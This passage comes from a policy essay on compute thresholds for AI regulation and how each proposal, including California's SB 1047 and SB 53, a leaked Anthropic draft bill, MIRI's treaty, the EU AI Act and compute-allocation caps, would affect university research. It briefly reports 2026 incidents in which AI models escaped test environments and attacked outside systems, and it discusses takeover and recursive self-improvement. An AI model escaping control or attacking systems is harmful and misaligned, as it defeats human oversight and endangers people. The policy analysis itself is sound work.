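Companies had more visible influence on the bill's text. An earlier version of California's SB 1047 created a Frontier Model Division to receive developers' certificates of compliance and extended the crime of perjury to cover them. In July 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for large changes. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a LessWrong post, quotes the company's proposal to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", which meant punishing companies for actual catastrophes instead of telling them in advance how to prevent one.

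In August the legislature removed the Division and the perjury provision, added the $10 million test for fine-tuning and narrowed the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm occurred. It kept a smaller Board of Frontier Models and left the 10^26 FLOP threshold unchanged. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while Meta, Google and OpenAI remained opposed.

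Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* summarizes his reason as overreach, because the bill applied strict standards even to basic AI functions. Newsom also objected that a law based on size could miss smaller, specialized models that were just as dangerous. This argument helped academic opponents defeat the bill, but it is uncomfortable for universities because it implies that a better law might cover smaller models.

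The veto also ended SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would have helped academics. The bill would have set up a consortium to design the cluster if the legislature funded it. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions a commitment to place the cluster within California's university system.

### What California enacted in 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Li, SB 1047's best-known academic critic, co-led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out their recommendations, and Wiener based SB 53, his successor to SB 1047, on them.

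Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its compute threshold is again 10^26 FLOP, but crossing it triggers much lighter duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes two levels.

| Developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Revenue of $500 million a year or less | Publish basic facts about each new model; report critical safety incidents to the state |
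| Revenue above $500 million | The same, plus publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report on assessments of those risks |

The revenue test shows how lobbying worked. At first, the bill defined a large developer by compute alone. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a test of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September legislators had raised it to $500 million. The committee lists this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped compulsory audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also reports that the law was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

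All the opponents the committee names are business groups, such as the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised its focus on large companies and its exemptions for smaller ones. Universities still gained something from the law, which revived CalCompute, again subject to funding, and gave public and private research institutions four of the 14 seats on the consortium that designs it.

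The revenue test would not necessarily help a university that trained a very large model. Many big universities take in far more than $500 million a year, so Stanford could fall into the stricter group while a startup with the same model did not. Universities avoid the law because their training runs use fewer FLOP than its threshold. The law also defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute in training to cross that threshold, so a laboratory that only fine-tunes a company's largest open model is not covered.

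California may still change the 10^26 FLOP threshold in its AI law, SB 53. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded the threshold when the law passed, and DeepSeek's latest models fell below it despite weak safeguards. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day need regulation too. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites public comments on them, so researchers can take part.

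*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says that California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover as it puts SB 53 into practice. It adds that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so a change in California could spread.

Events in 2026 worked against the lobbying. After AI models escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems, Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include independent testing at every stage of training, emergency shutdown powers and the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model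 designs its own successor without human input. Three of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations are professors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The wording of any new law will matter a great deal for universities. The Governor of California refers in one place to baseline standards for "all AI developers" and in another to standards for all AI companies. Marin and the Swiss team behind Apertus are developers but not companies. A cap on recursive self-improvement could also cover small academic experiments in automating AI research unless it exempted experiments below a certain size.

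### Anthropic's draft bill and the 10^25 line

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. That threshold, which is in dispute in Washington, is a tenth of California's and the same as the EU AI Act's.

Anyone could still train a model above the threshold. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes a system in which independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could ask a federal court to block a model, but only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack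 or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc mentions no exemption for research in the summary of the provisions.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the compute threshold the next day. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He said smaller companies and independent developers would have to pay for safeguards meant for far more capable systems, and that large companies could absorb those costs more easily.

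Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied that most of the company's 2026 Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, a threshold of 10^26 would miss most of a leading developer's models, and a threshold of 10^27 would miss even more. Sacks and McCandlish could both be right, because a few models may use much more compute than the rest, but outsiders can't easily check their figures.

Sacks's objection depends on the word "eventually." A run of 10^25 FLOP costs $19 million to $25 million at October's prices, which is too much for most startups today. Computing speed per dollar has grown about 1.3-fold a year, by Barnett's figures. If rental prices followed that trend, the cost would fall to around $2 million in about nine years, and many more companies could then exceed the threshold. The objection therefore doesn't describe 2026 well, but it is a reasonable warning about a threshold that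 Congress might leave unchanged for a decade.

The threshold would affect public research before it affected most Silicon Valley companies. A successor to Apertus 70B trained on twice as much text would exceed it. The Swiss team could still train that model, but the team or its funders might have to deal with an American evaluator to release it in the United States.

Safety advocates criticized the draft for different reasons. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, and may make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Critics also objected that the draft would override some state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal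 affairs team. Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws and said it was probably time to reconsider the "risk thresholds". By this he meant the amounts of harm that would justify blocking a model, which the company had copied from California law. None of the four main criticisms he answered was about the compute line.

### Researchers who ask for limits, and those who ask for compute

Some of the strongest pressure for limits now comes from AI company employees. "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 employee letter mentioned earlier, had more than 1,000 signatures by early August, compared with a little over 100 for a 2024 employee letter supporting SB 1047. The 2026 letter's central request, as quoted by AI Futures Project, is that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

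The letter's signatories did not propose a compute threshold or ask for an immediate halt. Their request concerns AI that automates frontier AI development, which is far from the ordinary work of a university laboratory. They were asking governments to prepare to limit the signatories' own employers, so it is hard to explain the letter as an attempt to burden smaller competitors. They also left the difficult choices open, including whether to limit compute at all.

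So far the letter has not produced a limit. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because he wanted America to stay ahead of China. The executive who had proposed pacing conceded that the two countries might not be able to agree on a limit that each could verify. Anthropic's draft bill also left out pacing. Cimino explained that some of the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law.

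Open-source groups have tended to ask for more compute. In March 2023, after another open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, the German nonprofit LAION started a petition for an international, publicly funded supercomputer with about 100,000 AI chips. Researchers would use it to train large open models and study their safety. The machine would exceed the hardware limits in most of the treaty proposals described earlier. LAION wanted to address the danger of powerful models by letting more people inspect them, whereas MIRI wants to stop anyone from building them, so no compromise on the number of FLOP would satisfy both.

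### Biologists and recombinant DNA

Scher and colleagues cite the Asilomar meeting as one precedent. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter calling for a voluntary worldwide pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might spread disease or resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar and agreed that all but the most hazardous work could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger.

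In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into rules for the scientists it funded. The rules assigned experiments to four levels of physical containment and banned some. They also set a limit of 10 litres on growing certain potentially harmful cultures.

Within a few years the NIH relaxed the rules, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only modest precautions. This was in large part because researchers found that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* most of them used survived poorly outside the laboratory and was very hard to turn into a dangerous germ. Lobbying also helped. When Congress considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977, the American Society for Microbiology and other scientists campaigned against them, and none passed. The rules therefore stayed with the NIH, a funding agency, which could revise them much more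 easily than Congress could revise a law.

The comparison with compute fails partly because biologists could test whether a strain was dangerous inside a sealed laboratory, and a strain that proved harmless generally stayed harmless. A training run of 10^24 FLOP may be harmless with today's algorithms but dangerous with those of 2030, so good results from past runs are weaker evidence for raising the limit. The biologists could also suspend much of the relevant research themselves because they were doing it, whereas university AI researchers can't suspend the largest training runs, which companies conduct.

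### Cryptographers and export controls

The dispute over cryptography was less friendly. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned the IEEE, an engineering society, that presenting new work on codes at a conference might break arms export law. Martin Hellman of Stanford took legal advice and presented his group's papers himself, to protect his students. In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, proposed as a compromise that authors voluntarily show papers to the NSA before publishing them.

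The rules on software also set a numerical limit. In the 1990s companies could easily export encryption only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an attacker must try. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, showed how weak this limit had become by breaking a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers. The government was already allowing 56-bit exports for companies that promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys, and in 2000 it removed most of the remaining limits.

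Software companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad, and customers could buy it from foreign firms anyway. Researchers also went to court. Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that the government could not require a licence to publish the program's source code. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court later withdrew that decision so that the case could be reheard. The rules of 2000 let people publish open-source encryption code online if they notified the government.

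Technical progress pushed the limit on encryption key length up because faster computers made short keys useless, but it gives regulators a reason to lower a compute ceiling. Enforcement also differs, since anyone could copy an encryption program, while a run of 10^24 FLOP needs hundreds of chips for months. The early cryptography rules are more like MIRI's proposed ban on research into training methods, which would also restrict ideas and publications. Universities would probably bring similar free-speech cases against that ban.

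### Does pressure raise thresholds, add exemptions or change who is covered?

| Case | Numerical limit | Who or what was covered |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Stayed at 10^26 FLOP | Added cost tests; dropped the performance test |
| SB 53 (2025) | Stayed at 10^26 FLOP | Added a revenue test of $100 million, then raised it to $500 million |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Still 10^25 FLOP in the debate on 30 November | Company promised to change the wording on state laws |
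| Recombinant DNA (1976 to early 1980s) | Containment levels fell | Exempted most experiments |
| Encryption exports (1990s to 2000) | Rose from 40 to 56 bits, then mostly disappeared | Freed published source code |

In the two completed compute disputes, pressure changed who was covered and made the duties lighter, but did not raise the compute threshold. Changing coverage suits both sides because legislators can keep a figure that experts have accepted, and small companies gain protection without arguing about how many FLOP are dangerous. In the two older cases, the limits themselves changed, but over several years and with the help of strong technical evidence.

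These cases are few and selectively chosen, and their compute thresholds were all high. Few organisations had models near 10^26 FLOP, so nobody had much reason to argue for 2 × 10^26 instead. A ceiling of 10^24 would forbid the main business of the largest AI companies, giving them strong reason to oppose the number. Universities might then share the companies' interests, as they did in the campaign to protect open models under SB 1047.

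The incidents of 2026 also created pressure for stricter rules, leading California to consider rules for all developers only a year after it had limited the main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A serious accident could tighten a compute ceiling faster than universities could organize to oppose the change, especially under MIRI's draft, which allows immediate emergency changes.

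The cost and revenue tests that eased the disputes in California would also be hard to fit into a treaty like MIRI's. A law that requires safety paperwork can exempt small organisations because they have less money to pay for compliance. That reason doesn't apply to a ban meant to prevent superintelligence, since a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be equally dangerous whether a professor or a company trained it.

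## Could exemptions or company-only limits protect ordinary research better?

Limiting only the largest developers would protect ordinary research best, because universities wouldn't have to ask permission or prove that their work was harmless. But it would also leave the most room for restricted research to continue outside those developers. Exemptions by purpose and special public facilities would keep a general limit in place, but officials would have to judge individual projects.

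To compare them, suppose a university wants to train a biology model with 5 billion parameters on 10 trillion letters of DNA. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per letter, this takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a seventh of what the largest Evo 2 model took. At 40% utilization, the run needs about 210,000 H100-hours, which would cost $580,000 to $740,000 at October 2026 prices. A server with eight H100s would take three years, while a shared cluster of 256 would take about five weeks.

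A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP with no exemptions would allow this project, but one of 10^23 would end it. Inspectors would only have to check the amount of compute, but they couldn't exempt a project that used three times the limit and posed little danger.

### MIRI's exemptions

Scher and colleagues would also let the treaty's technical body grant exceptions for safety evaluations and anything else that its head, the Director-General, considered safe. An exemption could let a project exceed the Strict Threshold under the body's supervision, or it could mean that projects between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are normally approved.

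The United States and China would appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall them. Either country could also veto an exemption. A university would therefore need the Director-General's approval and no veto from either government. The clause includes no application procedure, deadline or right of appeal for researchers.

The DNA model falls in the range that needs approval, so an exemption for medical technology might help. But it isn't clear that a general model of DNA is medical technology. It could help find the causes of a disease, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus. The Director-General could reasonably want to examine such a model more closely than one that reads X-rays.

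The draft treats any unauthorized AI development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so without an exemption, a good purpose would be no defence. A biologist who deliberately exceeded the limits would be in the same position as a company racing to build the most powerful AI in the world.

The exemption for safety evaluations could be the most useful to academics who study AI. To find out why a large model deceives its users, they may need to retrain it with one part of the training changed, and the ban would prevent that for the largest models. An exemption could allow it, but the experiment would produce another model of the size the treaty is meant to prevent, so the Director-General would have to decide whether the knowledge was worth the risk.

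Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad, and they would like to refine it to exclude obviously safe systems, such as spellcheckers and image recognition. A narrower definition would spare some scientific models without an exemption. But they worry that a treaty limited to today's methods would encourage developers to look for different ones, so they keep the definition broad for now.

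The clause doesn't settle what happens after an exempt model is finished. If a hospital published a medical model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, others could download it and use up to 10^23 FLOP of further training to adapt it to different purposes. An exemption by purpose would therefore need conditions on release as well as on training.

### The EU's exemptions for research and open models

The European Union's AI Act combines compute thresholds with exemptions for research. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

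The lower line, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Under these, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. The university's DNA model took more compute than that to train, but it would normally fall outside the definition because it produces only genetic sequences.

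Like the other thresholds that governments have adopted, these lines trigger duties and don't limit how much compute anyone may use.

The Act counts compute differently from MIRI's agreement. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the Act's total includes all the work meant to improve a model before its release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Apertus 70B and its 2026 update together took about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP of training, three-quarters of the upper line. Generating a lot of synthetic text, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, would bring a project's total closer to the line than its training runs alone.

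The Act has two exclusions for research. One covers models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development by companies as well as universities on any model before it reaches the market.

Publishing a model can end the protection. The Commission's guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. However, under the Act, supplying a model counts only if it happens in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the model is free. Whether the Act covers a university that gives away a model might therefore depend on circumstances such as whether it has a commercial partner.

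If the Act does apply, developers of open-source models don't have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model, as long as the licence is free and the parameters are public. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a larger successor to Apertus might not qualify.

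The guidelines also set a high threshold for people who modify existing models. Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Apertus 70B, that would be about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 22 times the level at which MIRI's agreement would ban further training.

Developers first decide for themselves whether their work counts as research, and the Commission's AI Office can investigate afterwards. This is sensible for a law that mostly requires documents, because a developer who gets it wrong can still write them. Under a compute ceiling, a later investigation would come too late, since the forbidden model would already exist.

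The exclusion for work before release would also defeat the purpose of a ceiling, because a company could train a model of any size, keep it private and use it to speed up its own research. Advocates of slowing AI worry about this, so lawmakers couldn't copy the Act's research exemption unchanged into a compute ceiling.

### Auditing and capping large developers

The AI Futures Project, whose August proposals included minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, published a more specific plan in November 2026. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have AI companies disclose how they use their compute and then cap the share that goes to making AI more capable. The plan has four main steps before any cap:

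1. The company records every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. For research jobs it also records the code and data.
2. People and AI systems sort the jobs by whether they help to improve capabilities. The company converts the hours on different chips to a common unit and estimates how much of its hardware was idle.
3. The company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks.
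4. An independent auditor checks them.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a fuller version of the plan on its own website, would also require each report to describe a random sample of about 30 projects that the company classed as unrelated to capabilities. Larger projects would be more likely to be sampled. In its illustration, a company without restrictions spends 66% of its compute on improving capabilities and 19% on serving customers. Under a 20% cap, the share spent on serving customers rises to 51%.

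Part of this already exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems so they can monitor such figures.

Larsen and Dean's main example is a 15% cap from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and that governments should use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement. Others connected with the project have used different numbers. Lifland (2026) mentions a 10% cap in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, and Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the project's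 plans gives 20%.

A cap on the share of compute a company can use for capabilities doesn't prevent large training runs. A company with 100,000 H100s that used 66% of them for capabilities could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. Under a 15% cap, the same run would take 28 weeks and leave none of the allowance for experiments.

The allowance would also grow as the company bought chips, so a fixed percentage would delay progress but not stop it. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% would reduce the compute for capabilities research by a factor of 4.4. If the company's stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has since 2022, that compute would return to its original level in about 15 months.

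Accuracy matters too. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% might be using 21%.

### What counts as improving capabilities?

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for a cap of this kind. They want restrictions on the activities it covers to slow AI development, even if companies relabel their projects, and they want experts to be able to apply it consistently.

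They point out that the simplest solution would be to count everything an AI company does, but they prefer to exempt outside customers' use of the models and some narrowly defined safety work and product development. Companies could then spend the rest of their compute on safety, and customer access would spread the benefits of AI and knowledge of what it can do. If the boundaries proved too hard to judge, they would drop the exemptions for safety work and product development.

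In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. Larsen and Dean similarly count anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, and they specifically include experiments on algorithms and data. An optimizer that a company developed to make its safety research cheaper would probably count as capabilities research.

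Westover and Sheffield also regard activities that need little computation as negligible. How a regulator classifies an activity matters little if it uses only a tiny share of the total computation. A company with 100,000 H100s has 33.6 million H100-hours available in two weeks. A typical academic week of computing uses about 210 H100-hours, or 0.0006% of that, and a run of 10^22 FLOP uses about 0.02%.

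This differs from an exemption for small experiments. The cap applies to a total, and a thousand runs of 10^22 FLOP would take up about a fifth of the company's two weeks, so auditors would have to consider similar small jobs together. Under a limit on each run, all thousand would be legal.

A definition this broad would be harmful if it applied to universities. A machine learning group has no customers, and nearly all its work might count as capabilities research. Under a 15% cap, the hypothetical laboratory with 10.5 H100s could use the equivalent of only 1.6 of them for that work. A university measured as a whole, however, might comply without changing anything, since computer scientists reserved only a small share of the time on the American cluster described earlier.

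The cap therefore needs a clear rule about who it covers, and a test based on an organisation's total compute would suit its purpose better than a blanket exemption for universities. CSIRO's 444 H100s could perform 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40% utilization, while a company with 100,000 could do 225 times as much. A threshold between the two would exempt CSIRO because of its size but still cover a university that acquired as much compute as the company.

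Universities could also feel the effects as customers. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share of compute that serves customers rises by a factor of 2.7, which could make it cheaper for academics to use companies' models. A rule that instead diverted compute from customers to safety research would have the opposite effect.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to compare taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Only the second delays new capabilities. In Gan's main scenario, extra early safety research using compute taken from customers reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested, which also cuts capabilities research, lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point. The starting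 risks are assumptions, and the result depends on how quickly safety research produces benefits, which nobody knows.

### Do the project's other plans limit the size of experiments or models?

The AI Futures Project's other 2026 plans mostly limit something other than the size of a run. In the opening description of *AI 2040*, a July scenario from the group, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and allows dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders. The description doesn't mention a FLOP limit on experiments. Making research public would suit universities much better than MIRI's restrictions on publishing.

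In August AI Futures Project offered four options for the United States. Besides the minimum shares, these were:

- a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, including those that companies use only internally
- a delay, perhaps of nine months, before companies could use a newly trained model for AI research
- a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors to judge whether each company was below it

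The pause would temporarily stop frontier training, but none of the four caps the FLOP used in an experiment. All four concern frontier companies.

In his November article, Lifland explains that a rule requiring certain safeguards might have to pause all training runs above a certain size until companies had put the safeguards in place. But he gives this as an example of how regulators could enforce safeguards, and he is more enthusiastic about a cap on research compute. If a government delayed only the large runs, he argues, companies would keep finding better methods and save them up. Progress could then jump when the government allowed a large run, or other countries could steal the unused methods in the meantime.

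This is a good argument against relying on a high ceiling alone, and it is also a problem for any plan that exempts universities. Universities invent useful training methods and normally publish them, so companies under a company-only cap could save up academic discoveries too.

In the project's newest paper, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a limit on the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity, and developers would agree not to go below a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI better. The paper calls the idea good but weaker than other options, partly because developers could game the measure.

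A perplexity limit set near the level of today's best models would hardly affect universities, whose models predict text much less well. It would also tighten automatically as methods improved, since developers would reach the limit with less compute. But it would miss progress in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, as Pachocki himself acknowledges, and it would be little use for comparing a language model with a model of DNA.

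### Supervised public facilities

A government could instead keep a low general ceiling and build a public computing centre where approved university projects could exceed it. None of the detailed proposals described above includes such a centre. The international laboratory MAGIC comes closest, but it would do its own research in secret rather than host university projects.

MIRI's agreement already includes inspected facilities and a power to grant exemptions, which are most of what such a centre would need. Together, these would allow, for example, a general limit of 10^23 FLOP and a limit of 10^24 FLOP inside the centre.

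A centre with 1,000 H100s would have about 8.8 million H100-hours a year, enough for around 40 projects the size of the DNA model if the chips were never idle. Renting that much computing would cost $24 million to $31 million a year at October's prices. This is a large sum for a university but well within what governments already spend. The $152 million that the NSF and Nvidia awarded Ai2 would pay for about five or six years of this.

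A centre of this size would need real supervision, because it could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month, but inspectors would have only one site to watch. MIRI's draft might require the site to be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights. The draft also asks countries to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computer hardware, which makes inspection easier. Many university supercomputers combine GPUs with ordinary processors, so building a dedicated centre might be simpler than adapting one of them.

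Scientists would mainly lose time and independence under this arrangement. Somebody would have to choose between projects, and universities with experienced grant-writing staff would probably win more often, as they would with licences. A committee might also prefer conventional proposals to an unusual idea from a doctoral student.

The centre would also need a policy on finished models. As a partial precedent, some statistical offices let approved researchers analyse confidential records in secure rooms, then check the results before releasing them. A computing centre could do something similar with a DNA model, releasing the scientific findings but keeping the parameters. Other researchers would then have to visit the centre to test the model, which would remove much of the benefit of open science. If the centre published the parameters, it would lose control of how people used them.

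The objection to exempting MAGIC applies here too, because training an uncontrollable model in a public facility doesn't make it safe. A supervised centre is useful only for runs that supervision would make acceptable. Training a biology model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP may be one of these, but supervision is a poor justification for letting a university train the most powerful general-purpose model in the world.

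### The DNA model under each rule

| Rule | What happens to the project | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ceiling of 10^24 FLOP | Allowed | Nobody needs to |
| Plain ceiling of 10^23 FLOP | Banned | Nobody can make an exception |
| MIRI's agreement without an exemption | Allowed if it uses listed methods and passes inspection | The technical body and American and Chinese inspectors |
| MIRI's agreement with a medical exemption | Approval becomes the normal outcome | The Director-General, subject to either country's veto |
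| EU AI Act | Allowed, probably with no duties for general-purpose models | The university at first; regulators can check later |
| Cap on large companies only | Allowed | Nobody, unless a large company takes part |
| Ceiling of 10^23 FLOP with a public centre | Allowed if the centre accepts it | The centre's committee |

The company-only cap would not restrict this project. The medical exemption and the public centre would each let it go ahead despite a low limit, but only after someone accepted the university's account of the model's purpose. Reviewers could also fairly ask whether the project needed so much compute, given MarinDNA's reported efficiency.

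The rules also differ in how easily officials could check them. Under a plain ceiling, officials would have to find large clusters and measure how much compute each run used. With a purpose exemption, they would also have to judge each project, and two experts could disagree about whether a model of DNA was medical research or a step towards more general AI. A public centre would require the same judgement but make the runs there easy to monitor. Officials would still have to look for secret runs elsewhere.

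A company-only cap involves far fewer organisations, but auditors would have to examine nearly everything those organisations did with their chips. Lifland argues that almost any serious limit would need audits like these, because companies could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. If he is right, the auditing burden is not a disadvantage specific to the company-only cap.

### Restricted work could move to whoever is exempt

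Any exemption gives developers a reason to do restricted work under it. If the exemption depends on a project's purpose, they can try to qualify by how they describe the project. A general-purpose model that can also answer medical questions might count as medical technology if officials looked only at its stated use. Officials could reduce this risk by judging what a model can do as well as what its developer plans to do with it.

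A company could get around a company-only cap by using compute outside the company. Dean and Larsen list this among the loopholes that worry them most, along with misclassified capabilities research. They want companies to state explicitly in their disclosures that they aren't using either loophole.

Universities are an obvious place for such work to go, even if nobody intends to break the rules. They already do joint projects with AI companies, such as Evo 2, and train many of the companies' future employees. A regulator could count joint projects towards the company's allowance, which would discourage companies from passing off their own research as academic work but also make them less willing to share their chips with academics.

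How much this matters depends on how much compute the exempt organisations have. If all universities stayed below a modest limit on total compute, they could take over many small experiments but not the largest training runs. The danger would grow if governments exempted universities by name and then built them much larger machines. A public centre would be less risky in this respect than hundreds of exempt campuses, because its inspectors could see every job. But a mistake by its committee could allow a larger run than any of those campuses could manage.
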